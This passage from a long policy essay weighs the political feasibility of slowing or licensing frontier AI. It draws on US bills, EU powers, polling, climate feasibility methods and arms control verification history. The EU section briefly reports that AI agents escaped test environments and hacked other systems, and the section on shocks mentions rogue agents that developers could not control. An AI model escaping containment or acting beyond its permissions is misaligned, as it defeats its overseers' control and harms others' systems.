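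All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That is true of what legislators are willing to propose, but the proposals are weaker evidence of what they can pass. Obernolte, a Republican, was the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in July, when Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed five original cosponsors from both parties. Trahan's revised version drops the bill's main concession to industry, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although she says they are still talking.

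### What the European Union can already do

The European Union has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation would have to continue for 150 days to reach that amount.

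This is not licensing, because a company can release a model in Europe without first getting the Commission's approval. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such testing, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Commission can keep a model off the European market but can't control how its developer uses it internally. That would be a large gap, because recursive self-improvement would happen internally. The SAFE AI draft would cover internal use.

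The European law is good evidence that democratic governments can adopt binding rules for frontier AI. It is weaker evidence about the United States, because most of the companies the Commission would restrain are American, and Europe would give up less of its own industry than the United States would.

### How much voters care

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% chose "too fast" and only 8% "too slowly". Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". A September Quinnipiac poll, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found that 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 73% combines mild worry with serious fear, and neither figure measures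 how many people would give something up to slow AI down or change their vote over the issue.

People who think the political will is missing argue that dislike of AI is widespread but shallow. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and these sceptics say that very few mention AI.

A small minority can outweigh a large majority if it cares more. Suppose 64% of voters want slower AI and 1% of them would switch their vote over it, while 8% want faster AI and 10% of them would switch. The first group would switch 0.64% of all votes and the second 0.8%. These switching rates are invented, but a poll that measures only opinions can't rule them out.

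The industry also has a lot of money at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while calling for regulation, has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Veronica Irwin of the newsletter Transformer expects AI-related spending in the 2028 campaign to far exceed what companies and their opponents spent on the 2026 midterms. Companies can also influence the text of a bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the company's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had openly advocated since June.

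Sceptics add that voters might punish a government for a pause that hurt share prices and jobs, because they would see the damage but not the catastrophe the pause had prevented. Politicians might prefer less disruptive measures, such as limits on how much water data centres use, which would please worried voters without slowing frontier AI.

The November 2026 midterms, the best recent test of these claims, gave mixed results. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, and judged strong AI legislation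 much more likely than before.

The midterms therefore weakened the argument about money more than the one about salience. Industry spending did not produce the results it was meant to, but there is little sign that many people chose their representative because of AI. Politicians may conclude that supporting AI regulation is now fairly safe. That could be enough for licensing, which most voters would barely notice, but not for a halt, which they would notice. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise expects that the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

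Attitudes could still harden before the next presidential election. A Transformer poll published in December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In the same series, Trahan urges Democrats not to wait until 2028 to regulate, and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urges his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast.

### Each slowdown has its own supporters

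People can support "slowing down AI" without supporting any particular law. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that the politics of pacing will stay confused until people say which kind they mean. He distinguishes three kinds: input limits, which reduce the compute or other resources that go into AI development; safety gates, which require a model to meet a standard before development continues; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress in a given time. He recommends combining all three in sequence.

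Input limits appeal to some people who have little interest in safety regulation. Leicht cites Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might shift compute from research to serving customers, and notes that cynics would say Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has also favoured putting compute into good products rather than into a process that might become uncontrollable. A laboratory whose main advantage is its research has more to lose from such a limit. Leicht worries that companies could easily game it.

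A different coalition supports safety gates. In a September letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), AI safety groups joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies in asking for mandatory standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. Their minimum demands did not include a slowdown. Some people who want a slowdown, including Lifland, doubt that officials could judge the risks well enough to run safety gates.

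Speed limits are closest to Amodei's position, since he lists them among his five principles for legislation as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Leicht thinks some technological optimists should support them too, because slower progress makes it less likely that politicians will panic, in which case they might nationalise the industry or decide who can build and use AI. But anyone who sees automated research as the main benefit of AI, or as the key to staying ahead of China, has a reason to object.

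A complete halt has the narrowest support among politicians. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical response, reports that Leicht argued in an earlier essay that a halt appeals to the radical wings of both parties but not to centrists. The most prominent bill of this kind fits his description. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

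A pause in AI development could gain support for reasons unrelated to extinction. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes a route to a pause driven mostly by distrust of AI and fear for jobs, with existential risk playing only a small part. It is unclear whether voters with these concerns would object to developing more capable AI or only to using it at work. A law written to satisfy them might keep AI out of hospitals and call centres but let laboratories train whatever they liked. They would also have no particular reason to insist that China stop. A reply to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that this makes a one-sided pause politically attractive, which is the outcome Amodei most wants to avoid.

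### Shocks

Analysts on both sides expect political will to depend partly on shocks, such as a serious AI accident or a sudden wave of layoffs. Those who call strong rules infeasible today often say that a shock could change their minds, and the events of 2026 partly support them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* said in July that AI oversight had gone within a week from something between a fringe issue and a bargaining chip to a serious subject with details worth fighting over. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited rogue agents that developers could not control, and he introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later. The incidents changed what legislators were willing to write, but had not produced a law by early December.

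Leicht thinks that the United States will try to pace AI in the near future, with or without a deal with China, because incidents will continue or because the speed of progress will alarm politicians. If nobody has prepared a good method, he expects politicians to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models.

Others object that nobody can plan on a shock, because its timing is unknown and an event large enough to make Congress act might be too large to recover from. The public might also blame something other than frontier development, such as foreign hackers or one careless company, and the resulting law would then address the wrong problem.

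The two views are often about different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the chance of an incident serious enough to make Congress act is 20% each year. The chance of at least one would be 36% over two years and 67% over five. Someone asked whether licensing could pass by the end of 2027 might reasonably ignore such incidents, but a forecast for 2031 that left them out would be badly wrong. A government can't count on an incident when deciding what to do now, but it can prepare for one.

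Preparation is also politically easier than regulation. Congress could pay CAISI to hire evaluators and improve its tests before deciding whether to adopt a licence, a cap or neither. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre through fiscal year 2029. The Foundation for American Innovation also supports heavy investment in CAISI, though it does not want the centre to be a regulator.

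## How climate researchers assess feasibility

Climate researchers argued about feasibility before AI researchers did. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Some observers dismissed even a 2°C limit as a "fantasy", while Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, suggested that reaching 1.5°C depended largely on political will. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) cites this disagreement as a reason to assess feasibility more systematically.

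Much of the optimism came from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and climate in one set of equations. A researcher sets a temperature limit, and the model calculates how fast each technology would have to grow or shrink to meet it. If the equations have a solution, that pathway is possible under the model's technical and economic assumptions. But the models leave out much of politics. Many scenarios apply the same carbon price in every country, including countries whose governments struggle to enforce the taxes and pollution laws they already have. Researchers developed explicit methods of assessing feasibility largely to find out which of these pathways governments could follow.

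### Costs and the capacity to bear them

*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". In its example, it is plausible that Anna will cross a lake if she gets a boat and learns to sail. Crossing is feasible for her if she already has the boat and is learning. Anyone who calls a policy feasible in this sense has to say which assumptions it depends on and give evidence for each.

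Climate researchers' method for assessing feasibility dates from 2019, when Jewell and Cherp asked, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, whether it was too late to keep warming below 1.5°C. They break a goal into specific actions, such as closing coal plants. For each action, they ask what the people who have to take it would lose in votes, energy security and money. They then compare those losses with those people's capacity to bear them. Economic capacity is the money to support new technology or compensate people who lose out. Institutional capacity is the ability to carry out a policy despite opposition.

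Coal power shows how researchers compare a policy's costs with a government's capacity to carry it out. By 2019, more than 50 countries, states and cities had joined an alliance that pledged to phase out coal power. Most members had high incomes, transparent governments and coal plants over 35 years old, and got less than 20% of their electricity from coal, so a phase-out would cost them little and they had high capacity to carry it out. China got about 70% of its electricity from coal, and its plants were 12 years old on average. The members' pledges affected less than 1% of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants, so the number of members was a poor guide to how feasible a global phase-out was.

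A country with high capacity can carry out a policy even when its costs are high. Germany had a large coal sector and fairly young plants, but its government negotiated an exit from coal with the interests involved and promised more than €40 billion to affected communities. Strong motivation can also make up for low capacity, though Jewell and Cherp consider such cases rare. Countries have usually needed a GDP of over $50 billion and a stable government before they could introduce nuclear power. Pakistan built a plant when its GDP was $13 billion, not long after a violent change of regime, because India was developing a nuclear bomb.

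Sometimes researchers can estimate how much cost people will tolerate. In a 2014 analysis that Jewell and Cherp praise, Jenkins found that the highest carbon price American businesses and households would accept was about a hundredth of the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. He concluded that the economically ideal carbon price was politically infeasible and that the country also needed other climate policies. Jenkins was writing for policymakers, so he treated them as free to choose and took everyone else's resistance as given.

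The method is weakest at distinguishing countries that lack capacity from countries that lack will. Income and quality of government are useful measures of capacity because researchers can observe them without knowing what a country decided about coal. But Pakistan found resources that researchers could not have predicted from its GDP and politics, so a government that looks incapable may just not care enough yet.

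### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view judges a case from its own details, such as the plan, the obstacles and what could be done about them. Someone who takes the outside view puts most of those details aside and looks at how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

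Climate models are an elaborate form of the inside view, which predicts an outcome by reasoning through its causes. This approach can include things that have never happened before and show which change would make the most difference. But nobody can list every cause, and extra detail tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate. Jewell and Cherp warn that adding more barriers to a model may make a scenario look realistic without making it so.

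The outside view uses the record of past cases, which already reflects the effects of lobbying, delays, bad luck and causes that no analyst thought of. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that, when people apply the inside and outside views with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to give a realistic estimate". But it explains little about why past cases turned out as they did, and it fails when something important has changed. The result also depends on the reference class, and people can choose one that suits them.

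Both the inside and outside views are common in the AI debate. Scher and Thiergart took the inside view when they rated verification mechanisms by the remaining engineering work. Grace took an informal outside view when she listed valuable technologies that societies had held back. Her list proves that restraint is possible, but to estimate properly how often it works, we would also need to count the failed attempts.

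### Plotting past cases

Jewell and Cherp combine the two views in a "feasibility space", a chart that shows a proposed action alongside past cases. They build it in five steps, illustrated here with the decline of coal in Asia's electricity supply.

1. Define the target case, including its scale and date. Here it is the fall in coal power over ten years in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C.
2. Choose reference cases. The researchers used past declines of coal, oil and gas in national and regional electricity systems.
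3. Measure all the cases on the same scale. They expressed each ten-year decline as a percentage of total electricity supply, so that large and small countries were comparable.
4. Plot the cases together with characteristics that affect the outcome, such as the size of the system and the growth in demand. Then mark the zones with many precedents, few precedents and none.
5. Place the target case on the chart, and return to the inside view to ask whether anything about it justifies expecting a different result.

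The second step takes the most judgment. Most of the hundreds of past declines happened in small countries whose experience is a poor guide to Asia, so the researchers excluded them. They also excluded declines caused by war or economic collapse. These exclusions are reasonable, but each one can change what counts as having a precedent. Researchers who define similarity strictly have too few cases for statistics, but loosening the definition lets in cases that critics can dismiss as irrelevant.

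The fifth step matters because reference cases and target cases often differ obviously. In a study of wind power, Jewell, Cherp and their colleagues compared global scenarios with the fastest growth achieved in 60 countries that produce about 95% of the world's electricity. Most of the useful cases came from rich countries that had pioneered wind power, while most of the growth in the scenarios takes place in poorer ones. Wind power might grow faster in latecomer countries because they can copy the pioneers, or slower because they have less money and weaker institutions, so the researchers checked separately whether it had grown faster there.

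An Australian plan to replace coal with wind and solar power shows how a policy can have a precedent for each part but not for the whole. The planned decline of coal in the 2020s resembles Britain's between 1988 and 1998. The decline in the 2030s resembles Britain's between 2007 and 2017, and France's move away from oil between 1974 and 1984. But Britain's decline stalled between those two periods, and its electricity demand was shrinking during the second. France replaced its oil mainly with nuclear power, which the Australian plan doesn't include.

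### Scoring a scenario against thresholds

Historical comparisons usually cover one action at a time, but a 1.5°C scenario requires dozens at once. Brutschin and colleagues developed a way to score whole scenarios on 24 indicators in five dimensions: geophysical, economic, technological, socio-cultural and institutional. For each indicator, they set thresholds for medium and high concern, based on historical data and earlier research where these existed. The table gives some of the thresholds, all for changes over a decade.

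| Indicator | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in wind's share of electricity | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Rise in nuclear power's share of electricity | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Coal power retired early | 20% | 50% |
| GDP lost because of climate policy | 5% | 10% |
| Fall in total energy demand | 10% | 20% |

Under the institutional indicator, a region is of high concern if its governance score is below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the scenario requires the region to cut emissions per person by more than 20% in a decade.

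Brutschin and colleagues then scored the 1.5°C scenarios from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Institutions raised by far the most concern, especially in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and the former Soviet region. Technology raised fairly little. Social and cultural obstacles seemed minor too, but the researchers are least confident in that result, because few scenarios relied on people changing their behaviour and many models produced little data on it. Delaying action by ten years made the scenarios less feasible overall, because governments had to do more later.

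The researchers present the scores as a guide to where problems are likely, not as a final judgment of feasibility, and they published an online tool that lets anyone change the thresholds. Two people who reach different conclusions can check whether their disagreement comes from the thresholds they chose or the weights they gave the dimensions.

Combining the scores is harder to justify. Suppose that low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, and that a scenario scores 1 in three dimensions and 3 in a fourth. Its ordinary average is 1.5, and its geometric mean, which the researchers use, is about 1.3. They chose the geometric mean to limit how far good scores can make up for bad ones, but it has the opposite effect when higher numbers mean more concern. Both averages make the scenario look fairly easy, although the fourth obstacle alone might stop it. A global AI halt could get a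 similarly reassuring average if inspections were easy and Chinese consent was impossible, so for policies like this a government learns more from the worst score than from the average.

### Putting weak institutions into the models

By 2022, the IPCC had found 97 scenarios that limited warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Overshoot means passing the limit and later coming back down, and "little" meant a better than even chance of peaking below 1.6°C. In *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (2024), Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues tested how such results change when models account for how well governments function.

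The researchers ran 20 scenarios on eight models. In the scenarios with institutional limits, they gave each region a maximum carbon price and a maximum yearly cut in emissions, both based on how effective its government was. They set the maximum cuts partly by looking at how fast countries had reduced sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that governments began to regulate earlier. The limits relaxed as a region's government became more effective over the century. In a more pessimistic version, government effectiveness stayed at its 2020 level.

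| Assumptions, with the most ambitious policy they allow | Likelihood of limiting peak warming |
|---|---|
| No institutional limits | About 50% for staying below 1.6°C |
| Institutional limits | 5–45% for staying below 1.6°C |
| Governance frozen at 2020 levels, with limits on technology and little change in energy demand | About 30–50% for staying below 2°C |

These figures give the likelihood that warming stays below a certain level if governments do as much as the assumed limits allow, so they resemble the chance that a serious attempt would succeed. They are not forecasts, because they don't include the chance that governments make such an attempt. The actual chance of staying below 1.6°C was lower, because most governments were not trying that hard. The range from 5% to 45% comes from differences between the models and uncertainty about how tightly institutions limit policy.

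Limits on technology affected the carbon price needed to meet a 2°C target much less than limits on institutions did. Technological limits changed the price by less than a factor of two in most models. Institutional limits made it two to three times as high in the best-governed countries, which had to make up for slower cuts elsewhere. With both kinds of limit, it was three to four times as high. Bertram and colleagues also found that using less energy and switching more of it to electricity would greatly reduce these prices.

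The approach makes an assumption about politics explicit and shows how much the results depend on it. The assumption is rough, though, because a government can provide public services well and still refuse to tax carbon. The United States scores well on government effectiveness, but that score is little help in predicting whether its president would sign a climate law or an AI law.

### How the judgments have fared

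In 2019, Jewell and Cherp correctly judged that costs would not fall and capacities would not rise fast enough to avoid overshooting 1.5°C. On 2 September 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the most stringent pathways available around the time of the Paris Agreement "are no longer feasible". Anderson (2026) reports in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* that the world could emit only 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onward and stay below the limit. At the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, it would emit that much in a little over three years. To stay within that amount, the world would have to cut emissions steadily to zero by 2031.

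UNEP had been more cautious a year earlier. Asked whether there was any chance of staying below 1.5°C, it answered "Technically, yes" but called the odds slim. The physical situation changed little over the following year, but UNEP mostly stopped separating what is physically possible from what governments might conceivably do.

Temperatures in 2026 are already close to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average for January to September at about 1.47°C above pre-industrial levels. By November, the EU's climate monitoring service considered it virtually certain that the whole year would exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). The limit refers to an average over decades, so one or two hot years don't breach it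 by themselves.

A correct forecast doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Jewell and Cherp expected overshoot because too few governments could bear the costs. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said in September that "we have climate procrastinated", which suggests that governments could have done more and chose not to. The temperature would have been the same whether governments were unable or unwilling to do more.

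Judgments about technology have a worse record. Jewell and Cherp note that forecasters misjudged future energy demand, the growth of nuclear power and, more recently, the cost of solar power. Solar and other clean technologies spread faster than expected. A model comparison published in 2009 concluded that the world could stay below 2°C of warming only if every country began cutting emissions together in 2010. Countries didn't do this, and global emissions kept rising. But Bertram and colleagues found in 2024 that the target could still be met at a manageable cost because clean technology had improved so quickly.

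Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories for storage underground, has instead fallen short of forecasts. One of the eight models relied on it growing rapidly before 2030, and Bertram and colleagues called those growth rates probably unrealistic given the technology's record. Since the errors went in both directions, forecasters can't correct them just by becoming more optimistic about everything. The difference may be partly due to the type of technology, since solar panels are small and factories can make millions of them, while a carbon capture plant is a large construction project. Brutschin and colleagues set stricter thresholds for technologies built in large units for this reason.

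Climate policy has made a good deal of progress despite the failure to meet 1.5°C. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, and by 2025 the policies in force pointed to about 2.8°C, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported from UNEP's figures. The September 2026 report put the figure at 2.6°C. If governments kept all their promises, warming would peak at about 1.8°C. Someone who correctly called 1.5°C infeasible in 2015 would still have been wrong to conclude that climate policy could achieve little.

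UNEP's Andersen said that 1.5°C "is still the goal" but that the world now has to approach it "from above", PBS reported in *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*. This is possible because temperatures could fall again if governments removed enough carbon dioxide from the air, although melted ice and extinct species would not come back. People who want to pause AI development would have no such second chance if a company released a catastrophically dangerous model.

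### Three objections

Thresholds based on history necessarily count against anything unprecedented. No country has ever phased out coal as fast as some scenarios require, so those scenarios are classed as unprecedented, however good the reasons for expecting something new. Defenders of the thresholds reply that the past also contained determined governments, falling costs and new technologies, and that critics should explain why these would have a larger effect in future. This is a good reply for coal, where there are many past cases, but a weaker one when the main cause of change is itself new. Brutschin and colleagues based their threshold for lost GDP partly on what governments had just spent on the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers setting the threshold in 2019 would have lacked that precedent, and might have ruled out spending that governments approved a year later.

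Critics also object that these methods leave out justice. Brutschin and colleagues exclude effects on hunger, poverty and inequality because they regard them as questions of desirability. But injustice can provoke resistance, as it did with France's carbon tax, so a scenario that closes mines without helping the miners may score as more feasible than it is. Justice also plays no part in setting institutional limits, which let badly governed countries cut emissions more slowly and require more from well-governed ones, which are mostly richer. Many people would consider this fair, but it results from estimates of what governments can do.

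Assessors can influence the people they assess. Many 1.5°C scenarios relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technology that hardly existed. Critics argued that including it in the scenarios made it seem feasible before anyone had checked who would pay for it or build it. Modellers who work closely with policymakers may also be reluctant to tell them that an official target is out of reach. But a negative assessment can discourage action. In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research institute's Bill Hare complained that UNEP's report said too little about phasing out fossil fuels and risked becoming a "call to apathy".

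### A compute cap and a licensing law in the same framework

The next table applies the comparison of costs and capacities to two AI policies, an American cap on research compute and an American licensing law.

| | Cap on research compute | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Required action | In Dean and Larsen's example, companies cut capabilities research from 66% of their compute to 20% | Developers wait for approval, as under the MONITOR Act |
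| Economic cost | Unknown | Unknown; depends on the length of delays and the number of refusals |
| Political cost | Unknown; could be high if growth or share prices suffer | Probably lower, since few voters would notice |
| Economic capacity | Companies could sell the freed compute to customers, but nobody knows for how much | Congress could pay for testing; a June draft proposed $100 million a year |
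| Institutional capacity | No regulator has the power; auditors might limit errors to 6%, but nobody has tried | CAISI can test models but cannot block them; about five laboratories to cover |
| Past cases | No government has capped research compute | Medicines and aircraft; informal approval of AI models in the United States since 2026 |

Researchers have good evidence on the required actions and on what regulators can do now. For licensing, they could also study past cases by measuring how long drug and aircraft regulators take to approve a product, how often they refuse, and how much political support those regulators needed at the start.

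The rows on cost are mostly guesswork. Nobody has estimated how much lost growth or delay companies and voters would accept from AI policy, as Jenkins did for carbon prices. The polls on slowing AI down measure people's opinions, not what they would give up. So people who call a cap politically feasible, like those who call it infeasible, are judging without measurements of its cost or of how much cost people would tolerate.

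Researchers cannot map a full feasibility space for a compute cap. They could see which countries pledged to give up coal because dozens had made the choice, but most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, which leaves too few countries to compare. The European Union's AI rules add little evidence because Europe has few frontier companies to restrain, just as the first countries to pledge had little coal power to give up.

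Researchers could fill some of the empty cells fairly soon. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it divides its compute, and if other companies did the same, economists could estimate how much each hour of research compute would earn if it served customers instead. If the government published data on the informal approvals in Washington, researchers could measure delays and refusals. Voters' reaction to a cap will be harder to measure before a government tries one.

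## How feasibility was judged in arms control, and what happened

Governments have much more experience limiting weapons than limiting AI. In several cases, experts had to judge beforehand whether anyone could police a limit, and later events showed how accurate their judgments were.

### The nuclear test ban

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The United States and the Soviet Union soon accepted that they should discuss a ban on nuclear tests, but they disagreed about where to start (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The Soviet government wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later, because it thought Western inspectors would spy. The American government wanted the controls first, because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

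Tests in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect from sound waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss detection, there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT.

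President Eisenhower saw the conference as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had at first refused to hold it, arguing that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. The Americans sent scientists and three junior State Department observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

The experts could calculate how many monitoring posts were needed to identify explosions of a given size, but the calculation didn't settle which size mattered. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain ambiguous.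 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* noted that inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one. The West wanted to inspect them all, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Both sides stopped testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate. In January 1959 the Americans announced that detection looked much harder after new tests in Nevada, and that the Geneva network would reach its 90% target only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress how many earthquakes might be mistaken for tests. The table shows how such estimates changed.

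| Date | Ambiguous earthquakes per year | Size of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1958, Geneva experts | 20–100 worldwide | 5 kilotons |
| 1959, Romney | 700–3,000 worldwide, including 100–500 in the Soviet Union and China | 5 kilotons |
| 1962, new American research | 10–15 in the Soviet Union | Magnitude 4.75 or above |
| Early 1970s | About zero in the Soviet Union and China | 5 kilotons |

Romney's figure combined several errors. He thought that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred each year, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He also used a formula that related the magnitude m of a test to its yield Y in kilotons:

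m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later research found that the equivalent yield was about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the same explosion produces a stronger signal. In February 1960 the Americans proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that threshold a month later. The talks stalled on other points, including inspections. If the two governments had signed, the treaty would have limited underground tests at that Soviet site to about an eighth of the yield American experts assumed.

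Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another doubt by showing that a bomb exploded inside a large enough underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one. The theory was sound, but hiding a test this way was hard in practice. The United States planned to build a cavity for a small test explosion for $3.2 million, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

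### Three inspections or seven

The Americans first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they had come down to seven, and Khrushchev was offering three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that 12 ambiguous events occur in a year, that one is a secret test, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would catch it 25% of the time, and seven would catch it 58% of the time. If three of the 12 were secret tests, three inspections would catch at least one 62% of the time, and seven would do so 95% of the time. Seismologists could estimate the number of ambiguous events, but senators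 still had to judge whether a chance such as 62% was enough. If the number of ambiguous events was really close to zero, as seismologists later found, three inspections would have been plenty.

The staffing of monitoring posts was an obstacle too. In February 1959, according to the Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*, the Soviet Union rejected international staff even for posts in India, Sweden and Mexico. The pause in testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest test series yet, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. During the pause, the American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation. An AI moratorium could fail in the same way if one side used it to stockpile data and improve algorithms for the day it ended.

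The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more willing to compromise. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the test ban treaty, and their negotiators finished in ten days. The treaty included no inspections, because each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory. Kennedy promised extensive underground testing to win the support of the American military chiefs, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

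The partial ban greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Meanwhile, the dispute had transformed seismology. American funding for the field had been about $0.7 million a year before 1960. The government now spent many times that and set up a worldwide network of about 125 stations. Researchers learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing waves that travel through the Earth with waves that travel along its surface. When the deep waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as an explosion's. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have beaten that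 standard about tenfold.

The experts who called a ban on underground tests impossible to verify were therefore judging by the instruments of 1963, and their conclusion held for only a few years. A comprehensive ban took far longer. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing monitoring methods that governments later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Better seismology might not have secured a full ban in 1963 either, since Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported one even with an agreed number of inspections.

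### Missiles, chemicals and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and the Soviet Union refused. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets.

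The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower system. Inspectors would monitor one production site, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Moscow had agreed to admit inspectors by 1987, so anyone who said in 1983 that it never would was wrong. But the right to inspect expired in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

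Chemical weapons looked even harder to police, because factories that make pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve gas. Around 1970, governments decided to negotiate a ban on biological weapons separately, largely because they expected that the inspections needed for a chemical ban would delay agreement on both. But in 1993 they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for routine inspections of civilian plants and allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another. The chemical industry helped design the inspection system. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. The convention has not stopped every violation. Syria used sarin after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. No member demanded a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

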